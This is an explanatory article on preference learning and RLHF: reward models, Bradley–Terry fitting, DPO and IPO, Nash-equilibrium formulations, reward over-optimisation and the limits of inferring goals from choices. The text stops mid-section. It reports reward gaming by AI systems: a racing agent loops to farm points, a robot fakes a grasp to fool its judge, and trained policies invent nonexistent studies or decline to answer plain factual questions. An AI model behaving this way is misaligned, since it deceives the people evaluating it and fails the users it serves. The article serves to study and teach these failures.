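# Preference learning and game theory as tools for specifying what AI systems should do

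## Why objectives are learned from people instead of written by hand

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a system's objective from people's judgements, most often about which of two behaviours is better. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. AI developers use both to specify what a system should do, because for most tasks nobody can write that down in full.

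The best-known case of a written objective going wrong comes from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Most players think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The team assumed that the score would still be a good enough measure of racing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the program learned to steer the boat into a lagoon and circle there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its score averaged 20 per cent above that of human players.

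The program correctly maximised the reward it was given. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward, which makes a task easier to learn by rewarding intermediate steps, and pointed out that such rewards can change which behaviour is optimal unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward equals the change in some quantity that depends on the boat's situation, such as distance along the course, so a boat that returns to where it began earns no net reward, ignoring discounting. The targets, however, gave a new reward on every lap. A careful designer could have fixed this, but only after noticing the loophole, which the people who chose the game for their benchmark had missed.

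In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a reward for backflips. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the clip that came closer to a backflip. The software fitted a reward function to those choices, reinforcement learning trained the robot on the fitted reward, and the person then compared clips of the new behaviour. About 900 comparisons were enough, and they took less than an hour. In that time the robot went through some 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The method fits a reward function because no person could have scored everything the robot tried.

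For comparison, the same team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula multiplied backward rotation by 1 plus 0.3 times the robot's height, with smaller terms for how the joints moved and for sliding backwards. The 0.3 weight can't be worked out from the idea of a backflip alone. The formula worked, but the team found the resulting flip much less elegant than the learned one.

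This is thin evidence on its own, since the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the elegance by eye. Better evidence comes from tasks with a known reward that was hidden from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the method used 700 comparisons and performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the program still failed to get past the first level of Qbert. Learned rewards also have loopholes. One robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which only looked like a grasp to the person judging.

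The loop from the second experiment, which became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shaped the chatbots of the following decade.

### Policy, reward, utility and preference

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, and training changes that rule. For the boat, the policy maps what is on the screen to a movement of the controls. For a language model, it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, such as each poem the model could write when asked for one.

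A reward is a number attached to what the system does, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to collect more of it. A utility measures how much an outcome is worth to somebody. The boat earned a high reward in the lagoon, but the result had little utility for the designers.

A preference is a relation between two things: this one is better than that one, for this person. Christiano and colleagues give an exact account of how preferences and rewards could fit together. A reward function r *generates* a person's preferences if the person prefers the first clip to the second whenever

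Σ r(first clip) > Σ r(second clip),

where each sum runs over all the moments of the clip. If such an r exists, finding it recovers the person's goal well enough to predict every choice between clips with unequal totals.

Choices between certain outcomes show the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. Suppose someone prefers response A to B and B to C. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, and so do 100, 2 and 1. We can distinguish the two sets by offering the person either B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. With the first set, the person is indifferent, because the toss is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as B. With the second, the toss is worth 50.5, so the person takes it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a utility function of this kind exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions: the person can compare any two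 options, has no circular preferences, considers no option so good or bad that no gamble can balance it, and does not reverse a preference between two options when each is mixed with the same chance of a third.

People's preferences fit these conditions poorly. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert argues that essentially none of them hold for the data developers collect, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is presented, and combine several qualities into one verdict. That may be too strong as an objection to fitting a number, which can predict choices usefully without being anybody's true utility, but it is a fair warning against reading the number as what the person wants. The vocabulary makes that mistake easy. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that "value" means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning and a moral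 principle in discussions of alignment, and that papers on RLHF use both senses.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. For example, two language-model policies answer the same question, and each can give a short or a long response. A person picks the response they prefer, and a policy's payoff is its probability of being picked. Suppose people prefer the short response to the long one 60 per cent of the time, and split evenly between two responses of the same length. Each cell gives the first policy's payoff, then the second's.

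| | Second policy: short | Second policy: long |
|---|---|---|
| **First policy: short** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| **First policy: long** | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game. Subtracting 0.5 from each payoff turns it into the more familiar zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, without changing how either player should play.

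A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Short against short is an equilibrium because a policy that switches to long drops from 0.5 to 0.4. Long against long is not, because either policy could rise to 0.6 by switching to short. The two mixed cells are not equilibria either, because the policy giving the long response does better by switching to short.

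Some games have no equilibrium unless the players can randomise. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so whichever faces they choose, one of them wants to switch. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. Randomised strategies suit language models, whose policies are already probability distributions.

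Players can also be on the same side. A person and a robot who meet in a corridor both want to get past. They pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, so the game has two equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium gives no basis for choosing between them. An equilibrium is an outcome that no player can improve on alone, so it is not necessarily a good one.

A designer can specify what an AI system should do in two ways. One is to infer an objective from people's judgements and have the system maximise it. The other is to set up a game, choose its players and payoffs, and derive the system's behaviour from the solution. The two approaches overlap more than their separate literatures suggest. Christiano and colleagues remark that their method is a special case of a cooperative game, in which the human can only state preferences.

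### Where the two tools came from

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people who cannot easily interfere with a machine should be sure of the purpose they put into it.

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the inference problem a standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method starts from good behaviour and looks for the reward behind it, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. They found that many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. The approach also needs somebody who can demonstrate the task, and no human can show a one-legged robot how its joints should move in a backflip. Learning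 from comparisons between attempts removed the need for a demonstration, since the person only has to recognise a good flip.

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the problem of inferring a person's reward as a game between the person and a robot. Both share the same reward, but only the person knows it at the start, which gives the person a reason to teach it and the robot a reason to learn it.

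RLHF reached general-purpose language models in 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write model answers and to rank the outputs of GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model. They used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores each response to predict human judgements, and then trained the language model to score highly. The contractors preferred the resulting model to the original of the same size, 175 billion parameters, 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size original. Judges who had produced none of the training data agreed at about the same rate, which is evidence that the model had not merely learned the contractors' tastes. Those judges were not necessarily representative of anyone else, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged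 that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves.

A year later, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) dropped the single score in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a policy towards the equilibrium of a game like the one in the table above, where the strategies are whole policies and the payoff is the probability of being preferred. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with considering this game first.

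### Preference data in 2026

Human comparisons no longer dominate the training of language models as they did in 2022. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change through developers' published reports. The recipe in 2022 and 2023 was demonstrations, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. In 2024, open recipes added training on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a sum, for example, or runs tests on code. DeepSeek's R1 made this kind of training central in January 2025. By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then merging them into one. The merged model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten specialists.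 Other models, including Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1, did not use this kind of merging.

These recipes still use preference data, but only in one stage or to train one specialist. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) starts with supervised training, then alternates between training specialists and merging them. Its successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes an "alignment teacher", a specialist in conversation that NVIDIA trained mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. During that training, a generative reward model scores the responses instead of a person. This is a language model that reasons in text before it gives a score. It compares each response with a fixed one from another company's model and averages its marks over a rubric. For two smaller models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) list much the same data: a set of human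 judgements called HelpSteer3, part of a public collection of votes from the comparison site Arena, and some synthetic safety data.

In AI training, "preference" no longer always means a human preference. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a stage of "preference optimization" in which the better response of each pair is the one with the correct answer. People still judge responses where no correct answer exists. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which no program can mark right or wrong.

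It is hard to tell how far this holds for the largest closed models. NVIDIA publishes more than most developers, and Lambert notes that very few release human preference data together with the method used to collect it.

### What the designer has to decide

Anyone who specifies behaviour with these tools has to make six decisions, roughly in this order. Christiano and colleagues made all six in 2017.

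1. Who judges. For the backflip it was the researchers. For most of the benchmark tasks it was contractors who had read a description of one or two sentences.
2. What they judge. The researchers chose short clips over single frames because each clip taught the reward function more. Judges could also call a pair equal, or decline to compare it.
3. How to model their choosing. The team used the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores, and added a 10 per cent chance that the judge answers at random.
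4. How to pool the judgements. Every comparison went into one database and one reward function, whoever had made it. The team suspected that disagreement between contractors was part of the reason why human labels often did worse than simulated ones on Atari.
5. What to optimise. The robot maximised the total predicted reward. Munos and colleagues would have it maximise its chance of being preferred to a rival, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues a reward that it still has to discover.
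6. What the system does with the uncertainty that remains. The team trained several reward predictors and showed people the clips on which the predictors disagreed most, a rule that on some tasks did worse than picking clips at random. The disagreement had no other use. When the robot moved, it acted on the predictors' average as if that were the goal.

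## Fitting a reward to human comparisons and training on it

### Collecting the judgements

An annotator usually sees a prompt with two responses and marks which is better and by how much. Lambert's *Preference Data* gives the example of a five-point scale that runs from A much better, through a tie, to B much better. Anthropic's early chatbot work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so annotators had to choose one response. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to which response won, so most of the detail is not used to train the reward model.

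Annotators can also rank several responses at once, and a ranking of four contains six pairs. Alternatively, they can rate each response separately, say from 1 to 5, and the developer pairs the top-rated response with a lower-rated one. The pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, were built this way from ratings by GPT-4. Thumbs up or down from ordinary users cost almost nothing, but each one rates a single response rather than comparing two, so they need a different training method. A preferred response is only better than the alternative, so the preferred answer to a maths question may still be wrong.

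*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected the human judgements behind some of its Nemotron models. The released set has 40,476 pairs of responses, and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions contributed. Three to five people judged each pair. They rated their preference on a six-point scale, or marked that neither response was valid, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use a language model.

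For each pair, the team then kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were still too far apart. The released data has a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Part of this high agreement comes from the filter, as the team acknowledges, so the figure is a poor guide to how often people agree about responses in general.

The instructions given to annotators shape the reward model. NVIDIA asked annotators judging code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. The team trained one reward model on the code judgements alone and tested it on the RM-Bench benchmark. The model picked the right response 94 per cent of the time when that response was also the longer or more heavily formatted one. When the wrong response was longer or more heavily formatted, the model picked the right one 52 per cent of the time,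 close to chance. The team attributes the high score to the instructions, which probably also explain the low one.

Lambert also stresses that annotators should judge responses from the model in training, or at least from a closely related one. Models differ in their phrasing and mistakes, so a reward model fitted to other models' responses has to extrapolate. Public data is therefore less suitable than responses from the developer's own model. For example, the HelpSteer3 responses come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and few developers are training any of those now.

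Fresh data is expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, which he considers small, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and more waste in the early batches. NVIDIA published its prompts, responses, labels and guidelines, but most of the data developers buy stays private. Nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and AI judgements used to train the latest models.

### From comparisons to scores

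The Bradley–Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip, gives every response a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. A lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent.

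To fit the scores, the developer looks for those that make the observed choices most probable. This is the same as minimising the average of

−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response))

over all the comparisons. Suppose people compare A with B 100 times and A wins 73. If d is A's lead in score, the log-likelihood is 73 log σ(d) + 27 log(1 − σ(d)). Its slope is 73 − 100σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = 0.73, so d = ln(73/27) = 0.995, or about 1. At that lead, the average loss is 0.58. A lead of 0 costs 0.69, and a lead of 3 costs 0.86, so the fit punishes an overconfident score more than having no opinion at all.

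With only two responses, we could read the answer off the tally, but a real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. It is normally a language model whose next-token prediction layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the whole network to lower the loss across many prompts, in the hope that the qualities that earned high scores in the training pairs also deserve them elsewhere.

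The model's probabilities depend only on differences in score, so a single score means nothing on its own, and adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2 and should win 88 per cent of the time. If people choose A over C only 60 per cent of the time, no set of scores fits all three results. The fit is even worse if they mostly prefer C to A, which creates a Condorcet cycle.

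### Training the policy on the scores

The developer now freezes the reward model and trains the policy π to maximise

(expected reward of π's responses) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it was before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that π produces. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as π produces more responses that π_ref would rarely have given. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

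This problem has an exact solution. Define a new policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective turns it into τ log Z − τ × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*. In words, the optimal policy takes the old probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the reward.

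If response A scores 1 higher than response B, the odds of A against B after training are the reference odds times exp(1/τ). If A and B are the only possible responses, A's probability after training is as follows.

| τ | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

With equal reference probabilities and τ = 1, the policy gives A exactly as often as people preferred it. At τ = 0.1, with the same data, the policy almost never gives the response that 27 per cent of people preferred. The right-hand column shows that a weak penalty can also make a rare response dominant, which a developer wants if that response is excellent.

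The values of τ used in practice look tiny beside these. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 0.05, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used 0.0001. The numbers aren't comparable across projects, since τ only has meaning relative to the scale of the reward. Training also changes the policy less than the formula implies. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the reward in the middle of training and found that the speed of the policy's initial response did not depend on τ. The policy levelled off at about half the implied change, so the closed form is a good guide to the direction in which a policy moves but a worse guide to where it ends up.

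### Direct preference optimization

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Developers therefore approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, using an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO), developed by Rafailov and colleagues, skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It follows from the closed form in four steps.

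1. Take logarithms of the solution and solve for the reward: r(y) = τ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.
2. Subtract the reward of B from the reward of A. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels.
3. Put the difference into the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that people prefer A is now σ(τ log(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) − τ log(π*(B)/π_ref(B))), which contains no reward.
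4. Replace π* with the policy in training and fit it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. The loss for each pair is −log σ(τ log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − τ log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))).

For the pair that splits 73 to 27, with equal reference probabilities and τ = 0.5, the best fit has 0.5 × log(π(A)/π(B)) = 0.995. The odds of A over B are therefore about 7.3 to 1, so A gets 88 per cent, the same as in the table.

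Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the policy has the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

Later results show a smaller gap between DPO and PPO. Malik and colleagues started from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. DPO on the same preference data raised the average to 60.3. PPO with any decent reward model scored about the same, and its best run scored slightly higher. DPO is simpler to run, but it learns only from a fixed set of response pairs. In PPO, the reward model scores new responses that the policy generates during training.

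### Near-unanimous comparisons

Suppose A beats B in all 100 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry likelihood then has no maximum, because a larger gap between their rewards always fits the data better. DPO therefore increases τ log(π(A)/π(B)) without limit, and B's probability goes towards zero for any value of τ, so the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the reference.

Unanimity is normal in a dataset that records one verdict per pair, since one win out of one is unanimous. One person who slightly preferred A produces the same label as a hundred people who all thought B was terrible. In practice, B keeps some probability because the network shares its parameters across prompts and developers stop training early. The two-stage method also has some protection that DPO lacks. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports the argument that fitting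 a separate reward model smooths the preferences, and that DPO loses this smoothing.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes what the policy maximises. Instead of a score, it uses the probability of being preferred to a response from some fixed policy μ, with the same KL penalty. The solution has the same form as before:

π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(average probability that y is preferred / τ).

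The exponent is bounded because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose μ samples A and B equally often, and A always beats B. A's average win probability is 0.75, because it ties with itself and beats B, while B's is 0.25. With equal reference probabilities, log(π(A)/π(B)) is 0.5/τ. For each labelled pair, IPO minimises the squared difference between the policy's log-ratio, measured relative to the reference, and a fixed target of 1/(2τ). DPO has no such target, and its loss keeps falling as the log-ratio grows.

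| τ | A's probability under DPO | A's probability under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | approaches 100% | 62% |
| 0.5 | approaches 100% | 73% |
| 0.1 | approaches 100% | 99.3% |

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a family of methods that includes both. Each maximises some increasing function of the preference probability p, minus the KL penalty. IPO uses p itself, and DPO in effect uses the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), provided the Bradley–Terry model holds. On the log-odds scale, raising p from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3, while raising it from 50 to 73 per cent adds only 1. Few designers would deliberately choose to value agreement this way.

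IPO has its own weaknesses. If the reference gives B ten times the probability of A, then at τ = 0.5 the target leaves A at about 21 per cent even though everyone prefers it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes the general point that the margin must be large enough to overcome the reference model's bias. The loss also constrains only the ratio between the two responses, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes, so both could lose probability to a third response that no annotator saw. DPO has the same problem. Finally, a response's average win rate depends on its opponents, so the solution changes with the responses that the developer samples for comparison. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this dependence.

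### Over-optimisation

The learned score is an estimate of a response's quality. Training steers the model towards responses with high scores, but some of those scores are high because the estimate is wrong. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

We can see this in the closed form with a small example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A model gives three responses with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 per cent, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature, which has a value of 1 for the rare response and 0 for the other two. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

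| Policy | Share of the rare response | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| τ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| τ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| τ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

This reward looks good on the reference policy's responses because it ranks the two common ones correctly and the rare one hardly ever comes up. Mild optimisation improves the policy, but strong optimisation leaves it worse than it was at the start.

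Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team used most of them to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

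If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = a/(2b). The team chose that curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

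Larger proxies and more data raised the peak gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

They also show that plain noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and true scores were also normally distributed, true quality would still rise with the proxy, only more slowly. It would rise half as fast if the noise and the true scores had equal variance. Something else must cause the fall, such as errors that are larger on the outputs that training pushes the policy toward.

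In recent experiments, a gap consistently opens between the learned score and measured quality, but quality does not always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps, using the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in learned score had no matching gain in gold score. In one run, that share rose from 7 per cent at step 50 to 39 per cent at the end. The gold score flattened rather than collapsing, which the team attributes to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a looser penalty, quality fell somewhat after its peak.

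In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a rubric instead of human comparisons, and the test was on a different set of medical questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then dropped, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

These results don't conflict, because imperfect rewards can produce different curves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a reward that is too high by the same amount for every response. This error does no harm because the ranking of responses is still correct. Errors matter if they favour the responses that training makes more common.

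DPO has no separate reward model, but it still suffers from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge quality and found that DPO-type methods follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

The most obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses, refit the reward model and train again. Wolf and colleagues did this four times in simulation, with a policy of 410 million parameters and a larger reward model in place of human labellers. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, and decreased most when they pooled the comparisons from every round. The improvements became smaller after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

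### Checking a reward model before trusting it

The basic check is to hold out some comparisons, fit the reward model on the rest, and count how often it scores the preferred response higher in the held-out comparisons. Low accuracy is a good reason to stop, but high accuracy is only weak evidence that the reward model is good, because the check covers only responses like those in the data. In the three-response example, the problem came from a response that almost never appeared in the data.

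Wang, Du and colleagues used a Qwen and a Llama reward model that were each right on 79.8 per cent of held-out pairs. In 97 to 100 per cent of probes, policies trained on the Qwen model's scores invented details about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Policies trained on the Llama model's scores left 67 or 98 per cent of plain factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy, and typically explained how to look the answer up. A developer could not have predicted from held-out agreement which of these faults to expect.

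*R-Align* (2026) supports the same conclusion for generative reward models. On HelpSteer3 data, the rate of correct verdicts correlated only weakly (0.37) with the quality of the trained policies. A score based on both the verdicts and the reasoning behind them correlated at 0.95. Many correct verdicts seem to have come from bad reasoning, which then failed on new responses.

Public benchmarks test reward models on responses from outside the developer's own data. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. In five areas, the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests that the model doesn't strongly favour one of them. The best model that Malik and colleagues tested averaged 84.1 overall, but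 only 66.3 on following precise instructions such as avoiding a particular letter.

How well these scores predict results depends on how the reward model is used. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results from picking the best of 16 responses. For PPO, the benchmark could identify the worst of 17 reward models, but all those scoring between about 50 and 68 produced similar policies. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise applying the top reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the top reward model.

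Benchmarks are even worse at predicting results when reward models have to match the tastes of individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks, and the best had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

A developer can test a reward model directly for length and style bias by changing a response's style but not its substance. RM-Bench does this with concise, long and formatted versions of right and wrong responses. NVIDIA's English reward model scored a concise right answer above a concise wrong one 84.6 per cent of the time, but only 59.8 per cent of the time when the wrong answer was long. For NVIDIA's multilingual model, the rate fell less, from 84.7 to 78.3 per cent.

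The multilingual model had the higher overall RM-Bench score and looks like the safer choice, but the policy that Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained with the English model did much better on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, at 87.0 against 69.8. The automated judges that mark such tests may also favor long answers, in which case the result is weak evidence of quality. But the English model also scored higher on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, so it may have been better at judging substance. A developer would need blind human comparisons of answers of similar length to find out.

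A test that takes less work is to strip the headings or bullet points from a response, keep every other character, and score it again. In experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, removing headings and bold type lowered a response's reward by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.03. Removing both lowered it by 0.49, far more than the sum, so a developer who tests one feature at a time can badly underestimate the bias.

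The same team used the closed form to forecast how editing a reward model would change a policy's behavior. They sampled several responses to each prompt, scored them with the old and new reward models, and checked whether a feature such as the number of headings correlated with a rise in score from the old model to the new one. If it did, they predicted that the policy would produce more of that feature. Over 54 training runs, the method predicted the right direction for all 20 changes on which its forecasts were consistent across starting policies.

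It was harder to forecast whether an edit would widen or narrow the gap between learned and gold scores. The forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly over the first 30 steps. By step 200, the ranking still held for three real upgrades but had reversed for the edits that the team had designed as experiments. The policy's responses had changed from the ones used to make the forecast, so a developer who relies on this check has to repeat it on fresh samples during training.

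## What human choices can and cannot reveal about goals

A reward model can agree with people's judgements and still be wrong about what they want. One possible cause, which Ng and Russell noticed in 2000, is that several rewards explain the same choices equally well (the identifiability problem). Another is misspecification, an error in the human model, which is the assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does. Every method of inferring goals needs such a model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a complete account of this link would answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. Any human model that a designer can use is therefore wrong to some degree, and the important question is how much damage the errors do.

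Most of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions. It usually assumes Boltzmann rationality, meaning that people choose noisily, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × the action's value). The parameter β measures how consistently the person chooses higher-value actions. With two responses to choose from and β = 1, this choice rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

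### Different rewards, same behaviour

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change how the options compare, and tasks with several steps allow more changes that preserve comparisons. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of three types of change.

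- Scaling multiplies the whole reward by a positive number.
- Potential shaping adds a potential-based reward, γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), to each step. Φ can be any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Along any path, all the added terms cancel except the one for the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. Adding a constant to every step is a special case if the task never ends. If the person can end the task early, a constant bonus gives them a reason to linger.
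- Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action but keeps the action's expected reward the same.

These changes are harmless until somebody uses the reward in a new setting. Suppose a person chooses to cross a frozen pond, where they slip one time in five, rather than take a path worth 5. One reward that fits this choice gives 10 for a clean crossing and −10 for a slip, so crossing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Another gives 5 for a clean crossing and 10 for a slip, which also comes to 6. If the ice begins to thaw and people slip half the time, crossing is worth 0 under the first reward and 7.5 under the second, so a system with the second reward would still send the person across the pond.

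Potential shaping can change which choice is best when the discount changes. Suppose the person can take 6 now, or walk to a halfway point and collect 10 there one step later. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 9. If the halfway point has a potential of 20, the shaped reward is 0.9 × 20 = 18 for reaching it and 10 − 20 = −10 for collecting the prize, so waiting is still worth 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9. But a system that plans with γ = 0.5 values waiting at 5 under the original reward and at 18 − 0.5 × 10 = 13 under the shaped one, so it takes the 6 under the original reward and waits under the shaped one.

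Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models of human behavior can guarantee an inferred reward with the right optimal policies once the environment's dynamics or the discount changes. Changing only the starting point does not cause this problem. Observing people in more than one environment can reduce the ambiguity, a result Skalse and Abate attribute to Cao and colleagues. In the pond example, a single observation of what the person does after the thaw would resolve the ambiguity.

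A version of this problem arises in language models, because the free constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A developer who sets one minimum score for all prompts, below which the system declines to answer, is assuming that scores can be compared across prompts, which the comparisons never measured.

### Goals and irrationality

Observing people in more environments does not separate their goals from how they pursue them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

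Take someone who drinks tea every morning and coffee every afternoon. At least three pairs fit.

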